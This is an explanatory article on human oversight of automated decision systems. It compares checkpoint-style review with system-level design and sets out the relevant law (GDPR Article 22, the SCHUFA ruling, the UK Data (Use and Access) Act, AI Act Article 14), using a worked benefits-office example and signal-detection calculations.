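# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions: Checking the Output or Designing the Whole System

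## Two ways of placing a human in an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people watch, check or correct software that makes decisions about people or situations. The software may follow fixed rules or run a trained model. Public bodies and companies use it to settle benefit claims, sift job applicants, approve credit and assist in diagnosis. It makes mistakes, and the usual remedy, in law and in management, is to have a person review its output. Research on human-machine work, some of it four decades old, suggests that the reviewer's judgment depends heavily on what information they receive, how long they have, whether they may say no, and whether they ever learn that they were wrong. If so, an organisation should design these conditions and test them together with the reviewer.

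### One office, described twice

A fictional benefits office uses software to approve or deny 10,000 claims, and 5% of the outputs are wrong. As a result, 500 claimants either receive money they aren't entitled to or are denied money they are owed. One team of caseworkers reviews all 10,000 outputs, and the wrong ones look no different from the correct ones.

A manager who thinks in terms of components sees software followed by a human check. If wrong decisions keep reaching claimants, the manager concludes that the check is weak and strengthens it, leaving the rest of the office unchanged. The manager gives caseworkers another training day and reminds them that they are free to overrule the software. The manager may also have a second caseworker confirm the first one's decision, an arrangement known as the four-eyes principle.

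A manager who thinks in terms of the system asks whether caseworkers can see the claimant's documents or only the software's verdict, how many minutes they get for each claim, and whether anyone tells them when a claimant wins an appeal. The manager also asks what happens to caseworkers who wrongly overrule the software or miss the daily target. This manager may also leave the caseworkers alone and work on the 5%, or stop using the software for a class of claims it handles badly. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example of this approach. It suggests that welfare software should recognise when income records conflict with the declared income, alert a person, and hand over the claim where necessary.

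The two managers hold different conceptions of oversight. On the **component-level conception**, an organisation supplies oversight by adding a person who checks, approves or overrides an automated output. On the **system-level conception**, oversight is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines, tasks and organisation, which the organisation must design and test together. The component-level manager can pass an inspection by showing that a qualified person has the power to overrule the software before a decision reaches the claimant. The system-level manager has to show that fewer wrong decisions get through, or that those that do cause less harm.

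*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the system-level conception. It grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity, often distributed across an organisation, and measures its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It separates the task (software, its users and the rules they work under) from the oversight of the task, which has its own people, tools and rules. In this framework, oversight usually needs at least three layers. In the benefits office, a caseworker who corrects a single claim would be providing real-time oversight. An analyst who notices that refusals of self-employed claimants have doubled, and has the software retrained, would be providing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who enforces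 the office's legal and contractual duties would provide the third layer.

These conceptions are the ends of a range, and an office can combine them. Gaube and colleagues keep the caseworker. A component-level manager who gives reviewers more time per claim has moved partway towards the other end. The EDPS is somewhere in the middle. It defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator and concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect, but much of its advice concerns employment contracts, working hours, training, screen design and audits.

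Component-level oversight has considerable advantages. A legislator can require a reviewer in one sentence, an inspector can verify that the reviewer exists, and a refused claimant has somebody to ask. Spreading oversight across an organisation loses some of that clarity. Gaube and colleagues met this problem when they tested their planning template on a hiring process. With two formally designated overseers, there was a risk that neither would take responsibility. They count this as a success for the template because it exposed the flaw, which seems fair. But for their trials in four domains, they report what people noticed while filling in a form, not how many errors were prevented.

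### The basic vocabulary

**Decision support** is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. In practice, the line between decision support and automated decision can disappear. In 2017 the police in Durham, in north-east England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated, and oversee it as such, when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

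A **reviewer** is the person assigned to check an automated output before or after it takes effect. If that person runs a machine, such as an aircraft, they are usually called an operator. **Rubber-stamping** means approving outputs as a matter of routine, without independent judgment.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence points elsewhere. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, adopts the standard formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and a commission error by acting on the machine's bad advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*,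 an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, found both. Correct support from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no such software. Whether the tool is worth having therefore depends on how often it is right.

**Over-reliance** means accepting machine outputs that are wrong, and **under-reliance** means rejecting ones that are right. A caseworker over-relies by passing one of the 500 bad decisions and under-relies by overturning one of the 9,500 good ones. Both terms describe outcomes, whatever the cause. A caseworker with twenty seconds per claim may thoroughly distrust the software and still pass everything it produces. This rubber-stamping is over-reliance, but it has little to do with automation bias, so training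 on automation bias would not fix it.

### Gate or switch

Writers on oversight commonly describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but use the phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define them by cause and effect. Under their definition, the two roles differ in what happens when the person contributes nothing.

A **human in the loop** is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an effective decision. A **human on the loop** stands outside a process that produces decisions unless someone from outside interferes, and can prevent, change or override a decision, or change or stop the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose the whole team in the benefits office goes on strike. If every decision needs a signature, no claimant gets a decision, but if decisions go out unless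 someone objects, all 10,000 go out, including the 500 wrong ones.

Older scales of automation do not mark this break. One influential scale ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. It places a computer that acts once a person approves just below one that gives the person a limited time to veto, though Baum and Laux hold that the second gives the person a different kind of role.

A switch can also operate at different times. Baum and Laux distinguish intervention while a decision is under way (synchronous), intervention after it, through periodic review (asynchronous), and intervention in advance, through limits that someone sets before the system runs (anticipatory). Applied to the benefits office, their scheme looks like this:

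| Arrangement | If the caseworker does nothing | Can the caseworker change this claimant's decision? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision waits for a signature | No decision issues | Yes | In the loop (gate) |
| Letters go out at 5 pm unless someone stops them | The decision issues | Yes | On the loop, during |
| The team audits last month's decisions and has the software adjusted | The decision has already issued | No, only later ones | On the loop, after |
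| The team sets a rule that the software may not refuse claims with conflicting income records, and revises it as results come in | The decision issues within the rule | Not individually | On the loop, in advance |

Which row applies does not depend on how much time passes before the review. If the office holds its letters until Friday so that the team can look through the week's batch first, Baum and Laux still count the review as synchronous, because it comes before the decisions take effect. The row does not depend on job title either, since one caseworker can be a gate for refusals and a switch for approvals. Similarly, the driver of a self-driving car may have to confirm each lane change, while the car picks its own route unless the driver overrules it. The car's emergency braking is too fast for either role, so the driver can influence it only in advance, through the sensitivity settings.

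The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because it can prevent harm to the individual. It warns that people whose cases fall outside an audit sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. For AI agents, software that carries out many steps on its own, Baum and Laux see more promise in limits set in advance, because an agent may act too quickly for a person to follow. The two positions are reasonably compatible because some decisions, such as a benefits letter, can usually wait a day for human review, while others, such as emergency braking, must be immediate.

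### Whose judgment is it?

Two people in the same causal position can differ in how they reach their view. Baum and Laux therefore also test whether the person could, in principle, form the same judgment by independent means. If so, the system has added information to reasoning that remains the person's own, and human and machine are "complementary", as when a judge weighs a risk score alongside the case file. If the judgment could not have had the same content without the system, the two form a "hybrid". Their clearest example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay.

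This dimension is separate from the other, so both gates and switches can be complementary or hybrid. A hybrid switch is an awkward combination because oversight needs an assessment that is at least partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive-care clinician who supervises an early-warning system and, after long use, has adopted its way of recognising danger. The clinician may override an alert but still be using the system's way of judging danger, having gradually and unintentionally lost the independence that oversight needs.

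In the benefits office, a caseworker who can open the claimant's payslips passes the test. One who sees only the software's summary probably fails, since any doubt about the claim would have to come from that summary. A weakness of the test is that it depends only on what the person could do in principle, so a caseworker who could open the payslips but never does also passes. Baum and Laux accept that independence comes in degrees and that measuring it requires empirical research.

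### The mandatory click

Suppose software fills in each decision, but no decision takes effect until a caseworker clicks "approve". The caseworker is fully in the loop because every decision requires that click. But if the caseworker approves 10,000 decisions without opening any files, and 500 of them are wrong, all 500 still take effect, just as they would if approval were automatic.

Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The caseworker who just clicks through decisions does not meet this definition, but a colleague who signs none of them might, if they monitor the decisions and have the training and authority to halt the process.

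Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. In their view, even a caseworker who reads each file and refuses to sign the bad ones has two roles, acting within the process as a signatory and watching it from outside as an overseer. These roles conflict because the same person is expected to keep claims moving and to stop the bad ones. Where an office cannot avoid the overlap, they suggest adding an independent layer of oversight above the front line, or designing the software to show where the caseworker's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

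Some of this is a choice of words, and they say openly that they are proposing a usage rather than surveying existing ones. They also set no threshold for "substantially", arguing that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Whatever the wording or threshold, a decision can require a person's click without that person checking it. The taxonomy alone does not favour either conception of oversight, since gate and switch are both places to put a person. The definition of an overseer does lean towards the system level, because reviewers get their preparation, time and authority mostly from an organisation.

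### Where the two conceptions come from

The system-level conception grew out of human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, while the component-level one owes much of its legal form to data-protection law. Woods and Hollnagel, in *Anomaly Response*, trace one branch of the research, cognitive systems engineering, to studies of control centres, particularly in nuclear plants. They describe how the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 prompted international efforts to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies. Aviation research contributed much of the early work on automation bias. Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who automate what they can may leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and little support for doing them. *The ironies of human factors*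 (2025) restates one of Bainbridge's ironies: designers install the automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the legal history to France. After a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link citizens' records through a single identifier, a 1978 law barred public and private bodies from judging a person's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile. For court decisions, the legislators left out the word "solely", which ruled out even decision support. A 1995 EU directive extended a milder version to every member state, and its successor is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Commission had already identified a weakness in this approach by 1992, when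 it warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result.

Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, brought the two lines together. Jones examined five areas of law, from railway safety to automated phone calls, and found policymakers "simply inserting or removing a human from the loop", which often left the value they meant to protect more exposed than before. When Congress required automatic couplers on American freight cars to protect railway workers, the rate of employee deaths and injuries rose at first. Jones attributes this to legislators ignoring how the workers would use the new equipment. Jones also finds that the European right to a human decision has done little against either human or machine error. Jones treats each case briefly and acknowledges that the five may not represent a general trend.

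## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. To apply the article, a lawyer works through three questions:

1. Has an organisation made a decision about this person?
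2. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects?
3. Does it rest solely on automated processing?

If all three answers are yes, the organisation may go ahead only where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards. In general, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene, and the organisation must give them meaningful information about the logic involved. If any answer is no, these protections do not apply, but the GDPR's general duties, such as accuracy and fairness, still do.

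### How a click changes the legal category

If the fictional benefits office lets its software decide all 10,000 claims alone, it needs a law that authorises this and sets out safeguards. The 500 claimants with wrong decisions could each ask for a person to look again. If the office instead pays someone to click "approve" on every decision, and the click counts as human involvement, the decisions no longer rest solely on automated processing. The same 500 claimants would then get the same wrong decisions, but without the right under Article 22 to demand a human review.

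Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this arrangement **quasi-automation**, an otherwise fully automated system that includes people only as a rubber stamp. Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. Wagner argues that most rules regulate either human or machine decisions, so it is unclear how they apply to arrangements that mix the two. If the mere presence of a reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22, organisations have an incentive to use the cheapest reviewer, because a careful one has the same legal effect.

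In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

That is a better test, but it is harder to enforce. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of the outputs, because 95% are correct, while a rubber-stamper would approve all of them. If an inspector pulled 20 files at random, the perfect reviewer would have about a one in three chance of having approved every one. To tell the two reviewers apart, the inspector would need many more files or some other evidence of how the reviewer worked.

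### A credit score that was already a decision

A nominal reviewer can also work for a different company from the one that runs the software. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with information on people's creditworthiness. It scores a person by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as those people did.

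A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and explained broadly how it calculates scores but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which elements it had used or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

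The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. For the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

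The court treated the score as the decision mainly because the law could otherwise be circumvented. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, since it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

The court asked how closely the outcome followed the score, not whether anyone at the bank had read the application or could have approved it. That question is about how the whole arrangement behaves, so a system-level manager would recognise it.

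The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", so a lender that turns down, for example, 70% of low scorers cannot tell whether it draws strongly on the score. Nor does the ruling describe the kind of human review that would take a decision outside Article 22. The argument about circumvention concerns three separate parties. A benefits office that runs its own software and employs its own caseworkers both makes the decision and holds the information, so the same gap does not arise. The "draws strongly" test may well apply there too, but the court did not have to decide that. It also left the German court to determine whether German law on credit scoring provides the legal authorisation SCHUFA would need.

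### "Meaningful" involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, which describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive approach built on safeguards. The main remaining restriction covers decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation may automate fully if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

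Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying kinds of case that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision, which suggests that the opportunity would be enough even if the official never used it.

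The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, has drafted guidance on the general test. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
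- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation acts on it, and expects the organisation to record how the reviewer took part. In the ICO's example, a manager who looks at the data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness is meaningfully involved. A bank that reviews an automated credit-limit decision only if the customer challenges it has no meaningful involvement in the original decision.

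The draft also does not count some forms of oversight that a system-level manager might value. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing or building the software does not count either, because that work happens long before anyone applies the system to a particular person. In the benefits office, a team that audits last month's decisions, or bars the software from refusing claims with conflicting income records, might prevent more errors than a hurried reviewer. But under the draft, this work would not make any individual decision less automated, so the office would still have to review all 10,000 claims properly or provide the safeguards for full automation.

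This guidance is not final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in mid-November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO's own evidence suggests that many organisations would fall short of the draft. The regulator engaged with over 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision making in recruitment*. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

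### What the AI Act requires, duty by duty

Article 22 and its British successor use the reviewer to sort decisions into legal categories. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes another route. For systems that it classes as high-risk, it requires human oversight in every case and tells developers to make that oversight possible. High-risk systems include many tools used in recruitment, credit assessment and policing, and AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text, which divides up the work as follows:

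| Paragraph | Duty | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Provider |
| 2 | Aim oversight at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Provider and deployer |
| 3 | Match oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and either build them in or identify ones for the deployer to carry out | Provider, then deployer |
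| 4(a) | Enable the overseer to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to watch for malfunctions | Provider |
| 4(b) | Enable the overseer to remain aware of automation bias | Provider |
| 4(c) | Enable the overseer to interpret the output correctly | Provider |
| 4(d) | Enable the overseer to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system at all | Provider |
| 4(e) | Enable the overseer to halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar | Provider |
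| 5 | For remote biometric identification, ensure that nobody acts on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it | Provider designs the measures, deployer follows them |

Most of these duties fall on the provider, before any reviewer has seen a case. If an interface shows a caseworker a verdict and hides the evidence, the fault may lie with the company that designed it. Article 14 also gives oversight a particular role in dealing with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The Act therefore already covers more than the reviewer's check of each output. Another article goes a little further by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

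Article 14 mostly lists what a reviewer should be able to do. It sets no minimum time per case and no limit on workload, and it does not require anyone to tell reviewers when they were wrong. An office could give a well-trained caseworker twenty seconds per claim without breaching any explicit limit in the article, although a regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed.

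The duty concerning automation bias is particularly modest. The provider must enable reviewers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, but it does not have to show that they rely on it less. A warning on the screen might satisfy the wording even if it changed no decisions. The duty would also be difficult to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a particular decision, a regulator would need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it, and for many decisions nobody can establish the correct answer.

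The two-person rule is the most concrete duty in the article. It covers systems that recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and each must confirm the match separately. That should reduce the risk that two overseers each leave responsibility to the other, a problem Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example. But a wide exemption covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can do great harm.

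The word "effectively" may cause the most trouble. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes effective oversight as hard to assess with traditional compliance testing. An inspector can confirm that a stop button and a training certificate exist, but neither proves that reviewers catch errors. Testing that would mean observing reviewers as they work on cases with known answers, which costs more and may need repeating whenever the software or the workload changes.

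### When the rules apply, and what may change

Article 14 has no enforcement record yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

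Older systems may have even longer to comply. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that already uses high-risk software might wait almost four more years before Article 14 applies to it.

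Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with a list of situations in which organisations may make one. The proposal would also clarify that full automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to hire nominal reviewers, since they could more often automate openly and provide the safeguards, including human intervention on request.

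None of this is law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. In June, two parliamentary committees had produced a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

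### Forty-one policies and a shared assumption

European law is part of a wider pattern. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including some from Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa. Green found three types of requirement:

- **Restrictions on solely automated decisions.** Article 22 is the best-known example.
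- **Emphasis on human discretion.** The official may use the software's output but must remain free to depart from it. In this spirit, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a defendant's risk score but must explain which other factors support the sentence.
- **Requirements for "meaningful" human input.** The reviewer needs real authority, competence and information. The UK's Article 22A, which came after the survey, belongs here, and Article 14 of the AI Act comes close.

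A benefits office could satisfy the first type with a click, at least on a literal reading. It could satisfy the second by telling caseworkers they are free to disagree, even if none ever does. The third requires more, but Green argues that all three depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. In Green's view, the policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would make organisations justify their use of an algorithm publicly before adopting it. The survey covers what policies require of governments, so the part of the argument about how often reviewers catch errors in practice depends on experiments.

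### The case for a checkpoint

The simplest argument for these rules is that regulators can enforce them. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers and failing to inform them properly. According to the authority, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, explains that the Dutch authority classed the deactivations as automated because no human intervened. The authority did not have to measure the software's accuracy or show that a reviewer would have done better.

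Uber disputes some of this. In a Reuters report on the Euronext website, the company said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) that Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling. The rule still works best in a case like this, where on the authority's account there was no reviewer at all. A company with a nominal reviewer would be harder to catch. Enforcement was slow even here, as the French drivers' complaint dates from 2020.

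Another practical advantage of checkpoint rules is that a regulator can enforce them without waiting for a victim to invoke them. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle". It applies whether or not the affected person relies on it, which matters for people who do not know that their refusal was automated.

Individuals also need a way to get wrong decisions corrected. Suppose the benefits office redesigned its whole system and cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. That would be a great improvement, but 100 claimants would still have wrong decisions. Each would need somebody who could look at the file, listen to an explanation and change the outcome. Audits and better software reduce the number of such claimants, but don't give those who remain someone who can review their case. Both the GDPR and the new UK law provide for this through a right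 to human intervention.

The last argument is that people have a claim to be judged by a person, even where software makes fewer mistakes. SCHUFA judged OQ by how people like her had behaved. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, contrasts this with individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits. Software that generalises from past cases can consider more and more details, but it still treats the person as a member of a group. A human can notice something relevant that no previous case contained, such as a fire that made a claimant miss a deadline. A human can also give reasons and answer for the decision, and many people consider it a matter of dignity to be able to argue with whoever judges them.

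Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that this establishes a general right. People also generalise, often less consistently than software and in ways that are harder to examine, so Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may be easier to defend. The objection is serious when the aim is to predict something measurable, such as whether a borrower will repay. It is weaker when the decision depends on circumstances the software never recorded, or on whether to make an exception. But the argument from dignity supports only reviewers who actually consider the case, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" without opening the file has not heard the claimant.

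## How a reviewer catches or misses a wrong output

A caseworker who does open the file still has to notice what is wrong with it. Reviewers have to detect the wrong outputs among a majority that are right. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only the danger of over-reliance, but under-reliance can do more damage when the software is usually right.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

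The number of errors left after review depends on three quantities:

- **e**, the machine's error rate, is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- **h**, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- **f**, the false-override rate, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns.

A share 1 − h of the wrong outputs gets past the reviewer. The right outputs make up 1 − e of the total, and the reviewer spoils a share f of them. After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is therefore:

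e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review it would be e, so review reduces the number of errors only if:

h·e > f(1 − e)

The left side is the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds.

In the fictional benefits office, the system's error rate, e, is 5%. Suppose the caseworkers catch 40% of the wrong outputs and overturn 3% of the right ones. They correct 200 of the 500 wrong decisions but overturn 285 of the 9,500 right ones. The office ends up with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than with no review. At the same false-override rate, the caseworkers would have to catch more than 57% of the wrong outputs (0.03 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05) to reduce the number of wrong decisions.

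Now suppose the supplier improves the software until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, and the caseworkers perform as before. They correct 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and overturn 297 of the 9,900 right ones, so errors rise from 100 to 357. Review now adds more errors than it removes because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to overturn. A higher catch rate can't fix this, since caseworkers who caught all 100 errors would still add 297 new ones. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 7% of claims wrong.

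These catch and override rates are invented, and real rates vary widely. A reviewer who approves every output has h = 0 and f = 0, so the review doesn't change the number of errors.

### When a weak reviewer is still worth having

The formula counts every error equally, which is often unreasonable. If M is the harm done by a wrong output that gets through, and O is the harm done by overturning a right one, review is worthwhile when:

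h·e·M > f(1 − e)·O

The cost of the reviewers' time then has to come out of whatever benefit remains.

Suppose the office reviews only refusals, of which there are 2,000, and 5% of them are wrong. If caseworkers again correct 40% of the wrong refusals and overturn 3% of the right ones, they approve 40 people who were entitled to money and 57 who were not, so errors rise from 100 to 117. But someone who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment costs the office some money. If the office considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong payment, the review is clearly worth having. It breaks even when a wrong refusal is about 1.4 times as bad. If the software got only 1% of refusals wrong, a wrong refusal would have to be about 7.4 times as bad for the review to break even.

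An override also does less harm if it only triggers a second look. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives the example of pill-checking software, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss could lead to a dispensing error. Tolerating many false alarms makes sense in such cases.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious would raise both h, the share of wrong outputs they catch, and f, the share of correct outputs they wrongly flag. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a standard psychological account of how people distinguish a signal from noise, to separate real improvement from mere suspicion.

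Suppose a caseworker reads each file and judges how suspicious the software's decision looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some look less suspicious than some correct ones. **Sensitivity** is how well the caseworker can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The **decision threshold** is how suspicious a decision must look before the caseworker overrules it. Langer and colleagues call a person's tendency to set this threshold high or low "response bias".

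In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula, which in the notation used here is:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the caseworkers in the example, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.88), or about 1.63. If their sensitivity stays the same and only their threshold moves, the results look like this:

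| Threshold | False-override rate (f) | Catch rate (h) | Errors left if 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong | Errors left if 100 of 10,000 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: overrules on slight doubt | 10% | 64% | 1,130 | 1,026 |
| Medium | 3% | 40% | 585 | 357 |
| High: overrules only on strong doubt | 0.5% | 17% | 462 | 132 |

When the component-level manager reminds caseworkers that they can overrule the software, this lowers their threshold for doing so. They catch more wrong decisions, but total errors nearly double, which the manager will miss if he or she counts only the catches. The high threshold in the table is close to the best possible for software with a 5% error rate, and it prevents only 38 of the 500 errors. If the software gets 1% of decisions wrong, even the ideal threshold prevents only about one error in 100.

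Caseworkers with this sensitivity therefore can't reduce errors much, wherever they set the threshold. If better evidence raised d′ to 3, a caseworker who overturned 0.5% of right decisions would catch about two thirds of the wrong ones and leave about 215 errors instead of 462.

Some changes to a reviewer's job unintentionally affect the threshold for rejecting an output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Bias in the Loop* that people accepted more of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took more effort. The strongest predictor of whether people detected errors was their existing attitude to AI.

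Langer and colleagues extend the theory from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Measuring a catch rate for unfairness also requires choosing a standard of fairness first. If the benefits software refuses self-employed claimants more often than others, one standard might call for equal refusal rates and another for equal rates of wrongful refusal. Two caseworkers with different standards could look at the same output and disagree about whether it was unfair.

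### Missing information and too little time

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the reviewer notices them and interprets them correctly. If the software misread a payslip and the caseworker sees only its summary, the cue that would reveal the error is missing. The caseworker can only guess, and so overturns right and wrong outputs at the same rate. Review then reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than half the time. Other errors, such as a doubling in refusals of self-employed claimants, are visible only across many cases.

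A reviewer also needs time to find the evidence. Reviewing 10,000 claims would take the team about 56 hours at twenty seconds per claim, but nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per claim, which is roughly a year's work for one person. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can make this problem worse by rewarding reviewers for accepting the AI's output quickly.

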